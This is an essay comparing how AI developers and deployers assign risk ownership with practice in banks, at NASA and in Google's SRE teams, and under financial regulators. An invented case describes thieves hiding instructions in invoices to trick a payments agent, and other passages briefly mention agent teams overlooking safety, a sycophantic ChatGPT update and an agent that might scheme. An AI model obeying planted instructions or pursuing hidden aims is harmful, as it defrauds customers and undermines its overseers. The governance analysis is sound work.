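Meta chose to change who reviews its products, without a scandal prompting it. In May 2025 the American broadcaster NPR reported, citing internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its reviews of privacy and social risks on services such as Instagram and WhatsApp. Previously, human reviewers had to approve most changes before launch. Under the new process, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an immediate decision from an AI system, with a list of requirements. The team would then confirm for itself that it had met them.

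Meta said that it wanted to make decisions faster, that it was automating only low-risk ones, and that people would still examine new or complicated issues. NPR's documents suggested that Meta was also considering automation in more sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. Former employees told NPR that product managers are not privacy experts and that their employers don't judge them mainly on privacy. Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation that October, and Business Insider reported that managers had attributed the cuts to progress with automated controls.

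Meta's reasoning is partly sound. Product teams create the risks, so they should do the routine checks. Commonwealth Bank moved work out of its risk function for the same reason. A reviewer who must approve hundreds of trivial changes also has little time to examine the dangerous ones.

The difficulty is deciding which changes are dangerous. If a product team's answers determine whether a person reviews its project, the team has a reason to describe the project as routine. Meta's engineers could slant their answers without feeling that they were cheating, much as some loan officers in Berg's study altered their figures.

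Random checks would help, but the samples need to be large. Suppose a company makes 1,000 changes a year, automates the review of 900 of them and wrongly treats nine of those 900 as safe. An auditor who picks 50 of the 900 at random has only about a 40% chance of picking any of the nine.

### Which banking patterns match?

| Case | Nearest thing to a risk owner | Overseer | Who decided | Closest banking pattern |
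| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Joint safety board | OpenAI's executives; Microsoft for the India test | Joint board and OpenAI's directors | Disputed at OpenAI; nobody named at Microsoft | Wells Fargo's managers kept dismissal figures from the board |
| Sycophancy update | Staff responsible for ChatGPT updates, not named | Safety testers, with standards that left out the problem | Nobody named | Wells Fargo's auditors tested controls without asking why staff were cheating |
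| Preparedness | Not public | Subject leads under the head of safety | Not public | Risk officers at JPMorgan and Wells Fargo answered to the business |
| Meta's reviews | Product teams | Automated system, with people for complex cases | Product team, within the system's requirements | Commonwealth Bank returned routine work to the business |

The joint safety board matches its banking counterpart best, if Hagey's sources are right. In both cases directors had the authority to act but relied on executives for facts that might have persuaded them to use it. The Preparedness case is the least certain match, because nobody has published the reporting line above Jain or shown that the reorganisation led to a worse decision.

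With OpenAI's sycophancy update, the numbers were reassuring but people were uneasy. At JPMorgan and Silicon Valley Bank, the numbers were alarming, and people explained them away or changed the model that produced them. All three companies gave more weight to the evidence that allowed them to carry on. A rule that reviewers must always trust the numbers, or always trust experienced staff, would therefore have prevented only some of these mistakes.

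None of the cases clearly shows capture. The reviewers at OpenAI seem to have kept their own opinions, and several lost arguments, resigned or lost their jobs. Capture would be hard to see from outside, though, because a reviewer who has come to agree with the product team has no reason to complain to a journalist or a court.

Four cases, three of them from one company, can't show how often oversight fails at AI developers. OpenAI may have worse problems than its competitors, or its problems may be better known because it has had more lawsuits, departures and press attention. Until 2024 some departing employees also had a financial reason to keep quiet. Fortune (2024) quotes Jacob Hilton, a former employee, as saying that his only reason for signing an agreement not to criticise the company was to avoid losing his shares. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken anyone's shares back, and that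 the threat should never have been in its documents.

Leaks and lawsuits also over-represent conflict, much as bank inquiries over-represent failures, because an employee whose warning leads to a quiet two-week delay has little reason to leak anything. The two delays that Kolter's committee requested became public because Kolter had to testify in Musk's lawsuit, and no similar trial has opened the records of Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

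## How can a safety team set conditions without owning every risk?

In several of the cases at OpenAI and Meta, the public record doesn't show who owned the risk. If a company leaves that unclear internally too, the safety team tends to end up owning the risk. The team can avoid this by writing the tests a product must pass and measuring the results, while a named product manager fixes the problems and someone with enough authority accepts the remaining risk. Banks, NASA and Google all have versions of this arrangement. It is easiest to run when a company can measure the possible harm and compensate the people who suffer it, but companies can do neither for the worst AI risks.

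### How safety teams become default owners

Suppose a safety researcher finds that a model will reveal customers' data if someone asks in the right way. The product team asks her to fix the flaw because she understands it best and the company has named nobody else to deal with it. When the flaw comes back six months later, her manager asks her what went wrong. She now owns the risk, although nobody decided that she should and she has no say over when the product ships.

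*Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019) describes an early version of this problem, based on interviews with 17 people at large technology companies. Most of them "owned" ethics as part of their job, which in corporate language meant overseeing it across the company without sole responsibility for it. Many struggled to work out where the job belonged or which executive it should report to. It was close to the work of the legal, safety, policy and research teams, and in practice it covered whatever those teams weren't doing, so it could expand to include any problem without an owner.

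For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, mostly current or former ethics staff at technology companies. Product teams were usually friendly, but some regarded ethics as "somebody else's problem" and tried to hand all of the work to the ethics staff, even when only the product team understood the model. The ethics staff couldn't require changes before a launch. One man had started the AI ethics work at his company but left because he expected to find a serious fault at the last minute and have to blow the whistle without any protection.

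Many of the 150 or so people whom Ali and colleagues contacted declined to be interviewed, and those who agreed may have been more likely to have complaints. But product managers describe the same gap from their own side, which supports the finding. Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 product managers and surveyed 303 people in product jobs for *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*. Some of the managers, usually at larger companies, assumed that another team was making sure the company used AI responsibly. One said he trusted that his colleagues had already approved the tool he was using. Another said that promotions depended on shipping products.

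The survey suggests that unclear standards are a bigger obstacle than unclear job descriptions. About 77% of respondents said that they or their team had trouble because it wasn't clear what "responsibility" looked like, while 17% complained of unclear expectations or relevance to their role. Written policies may help. Smith and colleagues found that the odds of someone doing adversarial testing (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) were about 14 times higher with a company policy on generative AI. Because these are odds rather than probabilities, the increase in the share of people testing would be smaller than 14-fold. If 5 in 100 people tested without a policy, about 43 in 100 would test with one. Some of the difference may also arise because careful companies are more likely both to write policies and to test.

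Safety and ethics work has become more professional since the first of these studies. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies of people who do this work and found more dedicated jobs and more routine testing, but also severe understaffing and continuing uncertainty about who owned the documentation. More than 120 of the studies reported that companies put building and launching AI ahead of this work. Hiring more safety staff therefore doesn't settle who owns a risk, and may make it easier for product teams to leave the risk to them.

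*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) offers a useful test of whether someone can reasonably own a risk. The person needs the authority to stop the activity, access to information about it, tools to change it, and time to act. If any of these is missing, the company should either supply it or move the responsibility to someone who has all four. For most product risks, moving the responsibility makes more sense, because a safety team with all four would in effect be running the product.

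### New products and risk limits in banks

Banks face a similar problem when they introduce new products. Suppose a trading desk wants to sell a new kind of bond. A manager on the desk sponsors the proposal and explains who would buy the bond and how the bank could lose money on it. Risk, compliance and technology staff then examine the proposal and attach conditions, but the sponsor owns the risk throughout. The staff might limit sales to €20 million until the bank's systems can value the bond every day. After six months they check whether the bond has behaved as the sponsor predicted, and they may lift the limit or recommend withdrawing the product.

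The European Banking Authority (EBA), which writes guidelines for EU banks and their supervisors, also expects the risk function to be involved when a bank changes an existing activity. The EBA's *Consultation Paper on draft amended Guidelines on internal governance* (2025) has separate sections on the function's role in material changes and in unapproved exposures. Without a rule about changes, a desk could get approval for a simple product and gradually turn it into a dangerous one. An AI company has the same problem if it approves a chatbot and later lets it send emails or spend money.

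The EBA has separate guidelines on retail banking products such as mortgages, which it first issued in 2016 and revised in June 2026. Companies that design these products must identify the intended customers and test the product, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *EBA revises guidelines on product oversight and governance for retail banking products* (2026). The EBA (2026) also expects companies to keep reviewing a product after it goes on sale. These rules are a better model for AI safety than rules about a bank's own losses, because they concern harm to the people who buy the product.

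A risk limit is a condition that still applies after launch. It needs a number and a breach procedure that sets out who hears about a breach, how quickly they must act, what has to stop in the meantime and who may raise the limit. Staff at JPMorgan and Credit Suisse breached risk limits for months without having to reduce the risk.

The surest way to enforce a condition is to make the response automatic. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of stock exchanges, which halt trading when prices move by an amount fixed in advance. Because the exchange sets that amount when markets are calm, nobody has to argue for a halt during a panic. An automatic halt will sometimes interrupt harmless activity, so it suits cases where a false alarm does much less harm than a missed disaster.

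### NASA's technical authority

In February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke apart during reentry, killing all seven astronauts. The investigation board recommended that NASA create an independent engineering authority because project managers were under pressure to keep to budgets and schedules. By May 2005, according to Government Executive's *Risky Business* (2005), NASA's chief engineer, Rex Geveden, had given 44 specialists in fields such as thermal analysis formal warrants to make technical decisions about safety without asking him first. They worked beside the project managers but were funded from separate accounts, so a project couldn't pressure them by cutting their funding.

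According to its *Technical Authority FAQs*, NASA later had three kinds of technical authority, covering engineering, safety and mission assurance, and health and medical. An example in NASA's *Waiver Process* shows how an authority limits a project without running it. NASA sets a minimum safety factor for a pressure tank, meaning how much stronger than necessary the tank must be, and the project designing the tank has chosen to add a further margin of its own.

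The project can set its own target above the required minimum, but it needs the authority's approval to go below it. For example, if NASA required the tank to withstand 1.5 times its expected pressure (the numbers here are invented) and the project had aimed for 2, the project manager could lower the target to 1.5 without asking the authority. She would need its approval to go down to 1.4.

The project manager must also tell the next level of management about such changes. NASA's *Waiver FAQs* explain that someone higher up may be relying on the old requirement without the project's knowledge. An AI company could easily have the same problem if a product team loosens a filter because its own product seems safe, without knowing that another team's risk assessment relies on that filter.

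NASA also separates agreeing that a risk is within limits from deciding to take it. Under NASA's *Agency Risk Management Procedural Requirements* (2022), one accountable individual, never a committee, makes each decision to accept a risk. An earlier NASA safety policy also required a safety official to approve the risk as acceptable. It separately required consent from the people who would be in danger and from someone in their chain of command, so an astronaut could refuse to board a spacecraft that the safety official had approved.

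Approving a risk as "acceptable" is only slightly different from accepting it. NASA tried to keep the two separate by defining the safety official's job as judging whether a hazard exceeded the limits of what anyone could accept. A safety team at an AI company could use the same definition and leave the decision about any model within the limits to the release lead or someone more senior.

This structure doesn't guarantee good decisions. In 2024 Boeing's Starliner spacecraft lost some of its ability to manoeuvre as it carried a crew to the space station. In February 2026 NASA published an investigation that blamed leadership mistakes and a breakdown in culture as well as faulty hardware. Michigan Public (2026) reported that the agency's head, Jared Isaacman, said the most troubling failure was in decision making and leadership. NASA had set up its technical authorities nearly two decades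 earlier. We don't know how many bad decisions they had prevented, but managers could evidently still make serious mistakes.

### Google's reliability engineers

At Google, site reliability engineers keep online services running. They take over much of a service's daily operation from the developers who wrote it, including answering the alarm when it fails at night. Developers want this help, but the engineers first carry out a production readiness review, described in Google's *The Evolving SRE Engagement Model*, to find out what the service needs to be reliable. Until the service passes, the developers have to answer the alarms themselves, which gives them a strong reason to fix whatever is causing them.

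The engineers also have ways to avoid permanently owning badly built software. Google caps operational work at 50% of their time, according to its *Tenets of SRE*. If a service produces too many alarms, Google Cloud suggests letting its developers choose whether to lose the engineers' support for that service or for some of their others. The developers then go back to answering the alarms for any service that loses support.

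With an *error budget*, a company also decides in advance what happens when a service is down for too long. If a service should be available 99.9% of the time, it can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once it exceeds that, the developers stop adding features for the month, according to TechBeacon's *SRE in practice*. The rule can work without a separate reliability team if developers and product owners have the discipline to follow it. Companies that can't count on that discipline need someone else to track the downtime.

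Safety teams can copy the entry conditions and the error budget more safely than the right to hand work back. When reliability engineers return a fragile service, its developers lose sleep, but a safety team that returns a misuse filter to people who can't maintain it may expose members of the public to harm. The safety team would therefore need the power to keep the product off until somebody competent takes over the filter.

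Google's *SRE Engagement Model* warns that this approach is less effective when a reliability team has too much complicated software to cover. A safety team of ten likewise can't write special conditions for 200 products. It would do better to give most products a standard set and spend its time on the few that could do serious harm.

### The parts of a working condition

These designs have several parts in common, and a condition is much weaker if one is missing.

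| Part | What the company does | What tends to happen without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Named owner with a budget | Gives one manager the job of meeting the condition and the money to do it | The safety team does the repairs and ends up running them |
| Testable condition | Agrees on a number and a method of measuring it before launch | "Safe enough" means whatever the most senior person thinks |
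| Separate measurer | Has someone other than the owner run the test | The owner chooses tests that the product will pass |
| Expiry date | Lets approval lapse unless someone renews it | An old approval covers a product that has since changed |
| Consequence fixed in advance | Decides what stops after a breach | Each breach starts a negotiation |
| Escalation path | Decides who must hear about a breach, and how soon | Bad news stops with the person who has most to lose |
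| Acceptance ladder | Sets how much remaining risk each level of management may accept | A junior manager accepts too much, or nobody clearly accepts it |

It is easy to forget that a risk owner needs a budget. UK banks must already name the senior managers who answer for particular risks, but a manager can't repair a fault without money. Rosenbacke and colleagues ask for a named decision-maker, a date, a number and a stop. They add that a company should either have used or tested its stop under independent observation, or admit that it hasn't.

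Choosing the number is often the hardest part of setting a condition. When one of the ethics workers Ali and colleagues interviewed recommended tools for measuring fairness, engineers asked whether the target was 80% or 85%, and there was often no clear answer. That was a fair question, and a safety team that wants to impose conditions has to be willing to choose a number and defend it, preferably by showing how much harm it would allow.

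### An invented example: an AI agent that makes payments

The company, people and numbers in this example are invented. Tallis has built an AI agent that reads and pays invoices for small businesses. A thief could hide instructions in an invoice that trick the agent into sending him money. *Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams* (2026) points out that when an AI agent does something harmful, the fault may lie with the model, the person who wrote its instructions, the owner of the tool it used or the manager who approved it. Tallis names its product head as the risk owner before launch to avoid arguing about who is responsible after a theft. She has £300,000 to spend on safeguards.

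The safety team sets three conditions:

1. Each month the team sends the agent 2,000 invoices containing tricks. The agent may pay no more than 10 of them.
2. The agent may send no more than £200,000 a minute without a person's confirmation.
3. In an unannounced monthly drill, staff must notice a run of false payments and stop the agent within 10 minutes.

The second and third conditions together limit the loss from a single attack to about £2 million, as long as staff react as quickly as they did in the drill. They need a good alarm to do that. Ordinary software alarms respond to errors, but an agent can pay a thief without any error, so Tallis's alarm responds to unusual patterns, such as many first-time payments to the same account.

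The first condition is stricter than it looks, because luck affects the result. An agent that fell for 0.5% of tricks would average 10 false payments per test, but it would make more than 10, and so fail, in about four tests out of ten. The product head therefore aims for 0.3%, because the agent would then fail only about one test in 25.

Tallis's board has decided how much risk each level of management may accept:

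| Possible loss from one incident, after safeguards | Who may accept it |
| --- | --- |
| Up to £500,000 | Product head |
| £500,000 to £5 million | Executive in charge of products |
| More than £5 million, if Tallis could repay everyone | Board |
| Death, serious injury or losses that Tallis couldn't repay | Nobody at Tallis |

A possible loss of £2 million is above the product head's limit, so the executive has to decide. He accepts the risk for 90 days. The head of safety reports to a different executive.

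On day 41 the agent pays 17 of the 2,000 trick invoices. An agent exactly at the limit would pay that many or more only about 3% of the time, so the agent has probably become worse. As Tallis agreed before launch, within four hours the agent stops paying anyone new without the customer's confirmation, though it still pays regular suppliers automatically.

The product head expects her engineers to take nine days to find the fault, and she asks for an exception to the restriction while they look. Thieves send Tallis's customers about 3,000 fraudulent invoices a month. At the new rate, the agent would pay about three more of these in nine days than the limit allows, costing perhaps £2,000. Keeping the restriction would cost Tallis £80,000 in fees. The safety team replies that thieves will send more invoices once they find a trick that works, and that nobody yet knows why the agent got worse.

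Both arguments are reasonable, but neither the product head nor the safety team can decide between them. At Tallis, an exception goes one level above the person who accepted the original risk, so the executive can't approve this one himself. He sends both arguments to the board's risk committee with his own opinion. The committee refuses the exception because the product head's estimate assumes that the thieves won't change their behaviour.

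Her engineers trace the fault to an update that changed how the agent reads attachments. In a new test on day 50, the agent pays only 5 of 2,000 trick invoices. Automatic payments to new recipients resume without another vote, because the team's only reason for restricting them no longer applies.

| | Before launch | After the breach | At day 90 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Product head | Proposes the launch and pays for the safeguards | Repairs the agent; requests an exception | Applies for renewal |
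| Safety team | Sets the conditions and runs the first tests | Reports the result to the other three the same day; tests the repair | Reports all results and proposes any changes to the conditions |
| Executive | Accepts the risk for 90 days | Passes on the request with his opinion | Decides whether to accept the risk again |
| Board | Decides who may accept how much | Refuses the exception through its risk committee | Reviews the breach and the request |

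If nobody renews the approval, the agent goes back to preparing payments for people to send. If a thief later steals money using a method the tests left out, the product head is accountable for the loss and the repair, and the safety team for the gap in its tests, provided it could reasonably have foreseen the method.

### Would it be better to let the safety team fix things?

An experiment with AI agents seems to support giving safety staff more power than Tallis does. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had to try to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000. They couldn't do both, so the experiment measured which goal they sacrificed.

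The researchers compared one agent working alone with a team of nine, in which a manager divided the job among eight programmers. With the most capable model, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's software was about 59 percentage points lower. Agents in teams were more likely to overlook dangers outside their own part of the job. Adding reviewers who could send work back did not reliably help, even when their instructions emphasised safety. Telling the programmers to report safety concerns to the manager did not reliably help either. The most reliable remedy was a written safety specification combined with a safety lead who could change any file.

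The experiment gives some evidence against limiting safety staff to setting conditions and reviewing results, because the successful safety lead could also do the repairs and so was partly an owner. But it also supports Tallis's use of a written target and a named individual with authority over the whole product, who at Tallis is the product head. Srinivasan and colleagues did not test a powerful owner who had to meet someone else's conditions, so their results don't show which arrangement is better.

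AI agents also have no bonuses or careers to protect. A human safety lead who could rewrite any part of a product might soon be responsible for its launch date too, and would then have the same reasons as anyone else to overlook a fault. The warning about reviewers who each check one part of a product is more useful. At least one of a safety team's conditions should apply to the finished product, as Tallis's trick invoices do.

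### Does a veto make the safety team a co-owner?

People may hold a team that can stop a launch partly responsible for every launch it allows. At the bank in Berg's study, staff blamed the risk managers for loans that went bad. But removing the veto isn't an attractive answer. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) compares AI companies whose safety reviewers have no veto with the failures behind Boeing's 737 MAX, an airliner model that had two crashes within five months.

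A narrower veto avoids much of the problem. Tallis's safety team can restrict the agent only when it fails a condition everyone knew about in advance. The product head then chooses whether to repair the agent, limit what it does or abandon it. Berg's risk managers had much wider discretion, because they judged each application as a whole and made the final decision.

The reply fails when a danger appears that none of the conditions cover. The safety team then needs an emergency power to hold a launch, perhaps for five working days, while someone more senior decides. Using that power directly influences the decision, and if the senior person lets the deadline pass without deciding, the company has in effect left the decision to the safety team or the product head.

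A veto also rewards excessive caution, because a reviewer who allows a disaster gets more blame than one who delays a useful product. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn against judging people only by their outcomes, because some surgeons judged this way refuse very sick patients to keep their death rates low. The safety team should therefore have to explain its false alarms as well as its misses.

### What if the owner can't judge the risk?

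A product head may know her customers well but know little about how someone could manipulate a model. If she signs whatever the safety team recommends, the team is making decisions that she will be blamed for.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) proposes a method for showing how well decision-makers understand a risk, so that others can assess their understanding. The researchers tried it on a fictional company, RobotCorp, which makes robots that work alongside people and wants an AI agent to write some of their software. The risk they considered was that the agent might scheme, or secretly pursue its own aims. A fictional case can show that the method can be used, but not that it leads to better decisions.

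Companies could start with a simpler check. Before Tallis's product head accepts ownership, the executive could ask her to explain, without the safety team's help, how a thief might get paid and what evidence would make her stop the agent. If she can't, she needs more training or the agent needs a different owner.

With the most advanced models, there may be no product manager who could pass such a test on, say, biological weapons. The company could then make a senior researcher the owner. That person would understand the danger better, but might also be the most eager to release the model. This is a weakness of separating the roles, and it gets worse as fewer people understand the models. Even so, a knowledgeable owner with a separate reviewer is safer than a safety team that owns the risk and reviews its own decisions.

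### Box-ticking

Conditions can also give people a reason to stop thinking. Metcalf and colleagues worried that ethics checklists would create an "illusion of completion", and years later Deng and colleagues found the same fear among practitioners. A product team that knows it must block 95% of test attacks may work only on those attacks.

Expiry dates help because they force the safety team to reconsider its tests. The team can also keep some test attacks secret and write new ones each month. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest counting how many decisions changed after someone challenged them. If a company held 60 reviews in a year and none of them changed anything, the reviews had probably become a formality, though it's possible that the products were excellent.

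None of this helps with a danger nobody thought to test for. OpenAI's sycophantic update did well on most of its tests, and the best warning came from testers who couldn't say exactly what was wrong. A safety team should therefore have some time to explore a product without a checklist. If it finds something troubling, it can use the emergency hold, but it will then have to defend a vague concern to people who want to launch.

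### Can any manager accept a catastrophic risk to outsiders?

Tallis's ladder works because the company can repay a customer who loses money. No executive can repay the victims of a pandemic, and the people at risk never agreed to let the company decide for them. They can't do much to protect themselves either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who gave developers of general-purpose AI median responsibility ratings of 4 or 5 out of 5 for nearly all of the 24 risks. For most risks, they gave the people affected only 2 or 3, because those people lacked the power to reduce the danger.

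A more recent NASA safety policy offers a partial answer by including consent from an authorised official who represents the people exposed to a potential hazard. An AI company's highest level of escalation could likewise be a person or body outside the company. For now, Rosenbacke and colleagues ask developers only to publish information such as who has the power to stop a model. The next step they describe is a contract giving that power to an outside supervisor, followed by a law.

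But an AI model can affect people in every country, and no official represents them all. A supervisor that the developer chose would have no public mandate, and the developer might not renew its contract after an unwelcome decision. Without a body with the authority to accept such a risk, the top level of the ladder has to stay as it is at Tallis, where nobody may accept it. The owner must then reduce the risk or keep the model switched off, even if a competitor with no such rule releases a similar one.

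## How should companies that use AI built by others divide the roles?

Tallis, the invented payments company, built its own AI agent, so its product head could tell her engineers to repair it. A company that buys a model from a developer can't do that, and often can't inspect the model either. The buyer knows its customers and decides what the model does for them. The developer knows how it trained and tested the model, but not what every buyer does with it. Each can easily assume the other has dealt with a danger.

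The *deployer*, the company that uses the model in its own product or operations, is the better owner of most of these risks because it chooses how the model is used, profits from that use and can stop it. But it needs people who can test the model in that use and restrict it, and a contract that gets them the information they need.

Developers' habits make this harder. For *Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"* (2023), David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers. Many thought the questions in responsible AI guidelines were beyond their power or outside their job, and left them to people earlier or later in the supply chain. Engineers build software from separate modules so that nobody has to understand the whole, which saves much work but also lets each engineer disclaim responsibility for what happens later in the chain. The interviews predate most of today's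 products built on general-purpose models, so they are better evidence of how the habit arose than of how common it is now.

### Model owners, validators and auditors

Banks have the most developed methods for handling this problem, because they have long used statistical models, many bought from other companies, to approve loans and value investments. *Model risk management* is the work of preventing harm from wrong or misused models. The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), widely known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7, was the main American text on it for fifteen years.

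Suppose a bank uses a model to predict which credit card customers will stop paying. Under SR 11-7, the head of the card business would normally be the model's owner and answer for its use and performance. She would have to make sure the model was validated, report any changes to it and give the validators whatever they needed.

The validators would check the model's assumptions and data, and later compare its predictions with what happened. If it predicted that 3% of customers would default and 5% did, they would want to know why. The risk-control staff who managed this work were supposed to have the authority to restrict the model's use. They could let the business use a model before validation was complete, but only temporarily and with safeguards such as a deadline or a limit on its use.

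Internal auditors would check whether validation happened on time and whether the validators had the right incentives to report faults. An auditor who had helped validate models could not assess the whole arrangement.

SR 11-7 also popularised the term "effective challenge". Under it, reviewers needed good incentives, competence and influence. Separation from the model's developers was one source of good incentives, along with pay and culture. A validator in a separate department would therefore not have met the standard if their bonus depended on quick approvals.

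The regulators also explained that a model's users can't do this job alone because they are less likely to question a result that benefits them and tend to focus on whatever affects their own performance or pay. The head of the card business would probably complain about a model that rejected too many good customers, but she might not notice one that approved too many bad ones until the company lost money.

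For models from outside vendors, the regulators applied the same principles with different methods. A bank was supposed to get evidence from the vendor about the model's design, test results and limitations, but it still had to validate its own use of the model. If it couldn't see the code, it could rely more on *sensitivity analysis* (changing the inputs to see how the outputs respond) and *benchmarking* (comparing the outputs with those of another model or method). It also needed a plan in case it lost the vendor.

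This division of duties suits deployers well because nobody has to understand how a model works inside to own its use. But regulators couldn't ensure that banks followed the intent of SR 11-7. Less than a year after they issued it, JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office adopted its flawed value-at-risk model with a central team's approval.

### The American replacement in 2026

On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2, 2026) is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The regulators said they wouldn't criticise a bank merely for not following it, but they could still act against unsafe practices or violations of law.

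| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Effective challenge requires | Incentives, competence and influence | Expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and standing to bring about change |
| Responsibility for model risk | Generally with the business units | With clearly identified individuals; no general rule about which unit |
| Power to restrict a model | Explicitly given to control staff | No explicit statement, beyond the standing that challengers need |
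| Use before validation | Temporary exceptions, with other controls | Possible for reasons such as urgent business need, with other controls |
| Generative AI | Not mentioned | Outside the scope |

Under the new text, the quality of validation also depends on how rigorous and effective the review is, not on how the bank organises its risk function. There is a good argument for this, because separation is little use when reviewers lack expertise, as at Société Générale. But a bank could also use the new wording to justify putting its validators in the team that builds the models, if it convinced itself they were still independent enough. Removing the explicit power to restrict a model seems harder to defend, since the risk managers in Berg's study could refuse a loan.

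The regulators left out generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which takes actions, because both are new and changing quickly. They told banks to use their existing risk management to choose suitable controls. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes this approach for leaving bankers to work out many of the problems themselves.

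SR 11-7 wouldn't have solved the problem either, because it covered only models whose output was quantitative. A language model that scores transactions for fraud would have qualified, but one that answers customers' questions in ordinary sentences probably wouldn't. SR 11-7's methods also don't fully carry over to chatbots. A credit model's mistakes show up when borrowers stop paying, but a customer who gets a wrong answer from a chatbot may never find out.

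In April the regulators also planned to ask banks how they use generative and agentic AI, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). In November the OCC gave its examiners a framework. Following an executive order, the framework uses the term "Super Intelligence" for AI, including ordinary AI systems (OCC, 2026).

The OCC's examiners may judge a system more by what could go wrong and how much it can do without a person than by how sophisticated it is. The OCC points out that a simple program allowed to start payments could be more dangerous than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. This rule is useful for any deployer because a company can usually judge the consequences of a mistake without seeing inside the model.

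*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists some arrangements that banks may adopt, such as naming an accountable executive and an owner for each use, and requiring approval at important stages. Banks don't have to adopt them, since the framework creates no new expectations, but it gives a bank's risk staff some idea of what an examiner might ask.

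For smaller banks, the pressure comes from state regulators. Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reports that the regulators' umbrella group in September published questions, document requests and risk tiers for examiners. State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, including many smaller than the banks SR 26-2 is aimed at.

### Singapore and the UK

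Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), issued guidelines on October 7, 2026 that hold financial institutions accountable for the AI they use in their services, even if another company developed, operates or provides it, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) reports that the guidelines cover every financial institution and all kinds of AI, but let firms adapt their approach to the risk.

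Firms have until October 7, 2027 to prepare for the parts of the guidelines on oversight and risk management systems, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. The parts on controls over an AI system's life cycle and the capability to manage it start a year later. MAS also plans to consult the industry in 2027 about further guidance on AI agents, according to *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (Tan, 2026).

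MAS's approach makes an insurer accountable even if it is too small to force a large AI developer to explain how its model works. Accountability gives the insurer a reason to use the model for something less dangerous if it can't learn enough about it to use it for deciding claims. Holding the insurer accountable may seem unfair, but unlike its customers, it can choose how the model is used.

The UK relies more on existing rules. Its 2023 model risk principles for banks don't single out any technology, but regulators deliberately included factors relevant to AI, partly because firms had raised concerns about using other companies' models and data. Financial Institutions News' *BoE and PRA respond on AI in financial services* says the regulators intended to build on those principles in 2026. When a bank buys a model, the UK's senior manager rules already make an executive accountable for the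 business that uses it.

In January 2026 the Treasury Committee, a group of British MPs, published a report on whether regulators were doing enough about the risks of AI in finance. The committee published the replies in April, and Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026) summarises them. The Treasury agreed with the MPs that safe adoption of AI offered significant opportunities as well as risks.

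### Who is accountable inside financial firms?

The best official evidence is *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (November 2024), a survey of about 120 firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Three-quarters of the firms were using AI, up from 58% in 2022. About a third of their uses relied on another company's system, up from 17% two years earlier, according to Financial Institutions News' *BoE and FCA report on AI in financial services*.

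In the survey, 84% of firms reported having a person accountable for their approach to AI, and 72% said their executive leadership was accountable for particular uses. But most firms named three or more accountable people or bodies. That could be sensible if one owned the risk, another oversaw it and a third set policy. It could also spread responsibility so widely that no one could be held to account. The figures don't distinguish between these two cases.

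A larger worry is that the accountable people may not have understood the AI they were accountable for. Only 34% of firms said they completely understood the AI they used, and 46% said they partially understood it. Firms tended to understand other companies' models less well than their own. These answers were self-reported, and firms' actual understanding could be worse, because a firm that knows little about a model may not realise how little it knows.

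The survey is two years old, and AI has changed a great deal since. In its *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, the Bank of England promised a fourth edition for 2026. *An eye on AI in financial services*, by the law firm Burges Salmon, summarises a global survey which found that regulators, financial firms and vendors had different views about how to share responsibility. A bank and a supplier that already disagree about this are unlikely to settle it after something goes wrong.

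### Who may waive a safeguard in the US government?

Government agencies also deploy AI, and they sometimes have good reasons to skip a safeguard. In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued Memorandum M-25-21, which set minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI. The term covered systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. The safeguards included testing before use and a written assessment of likely effects.

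An agency's chief AI officer could waive a safeguard for a particular system, but only with a written finding that applying it would increase risk overall or seriously obstruct the agency's critical work. The officer also had to report the waiver to OMB. This is better than letting the manager who wants the system decide, and other people can check the written record.

But OMB also wanted chief AI officers to promote the use of AI in their agencies. An officer who has spent a year persuading a department to adopt a system is badly placed to judge whether it can skip a test. An agency could avoid this by letting the officer recommend waivers but having someone with no stake in adoption approve them. SR 11-7's temporary exceptions were safer in one respect, because they came with deadlines or limits on use.

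### Providers and deployers under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act divides duties between providers, who develop an AI system and supply it under their own name, and deployers, who use it. For high-risk systems, such as those that judge whether a person can repay a loan, the provider must manage the system's risks, document it and design it so that people can oversee it. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and report serious incidents. The duties for high-risk systems have not yet taken effect.

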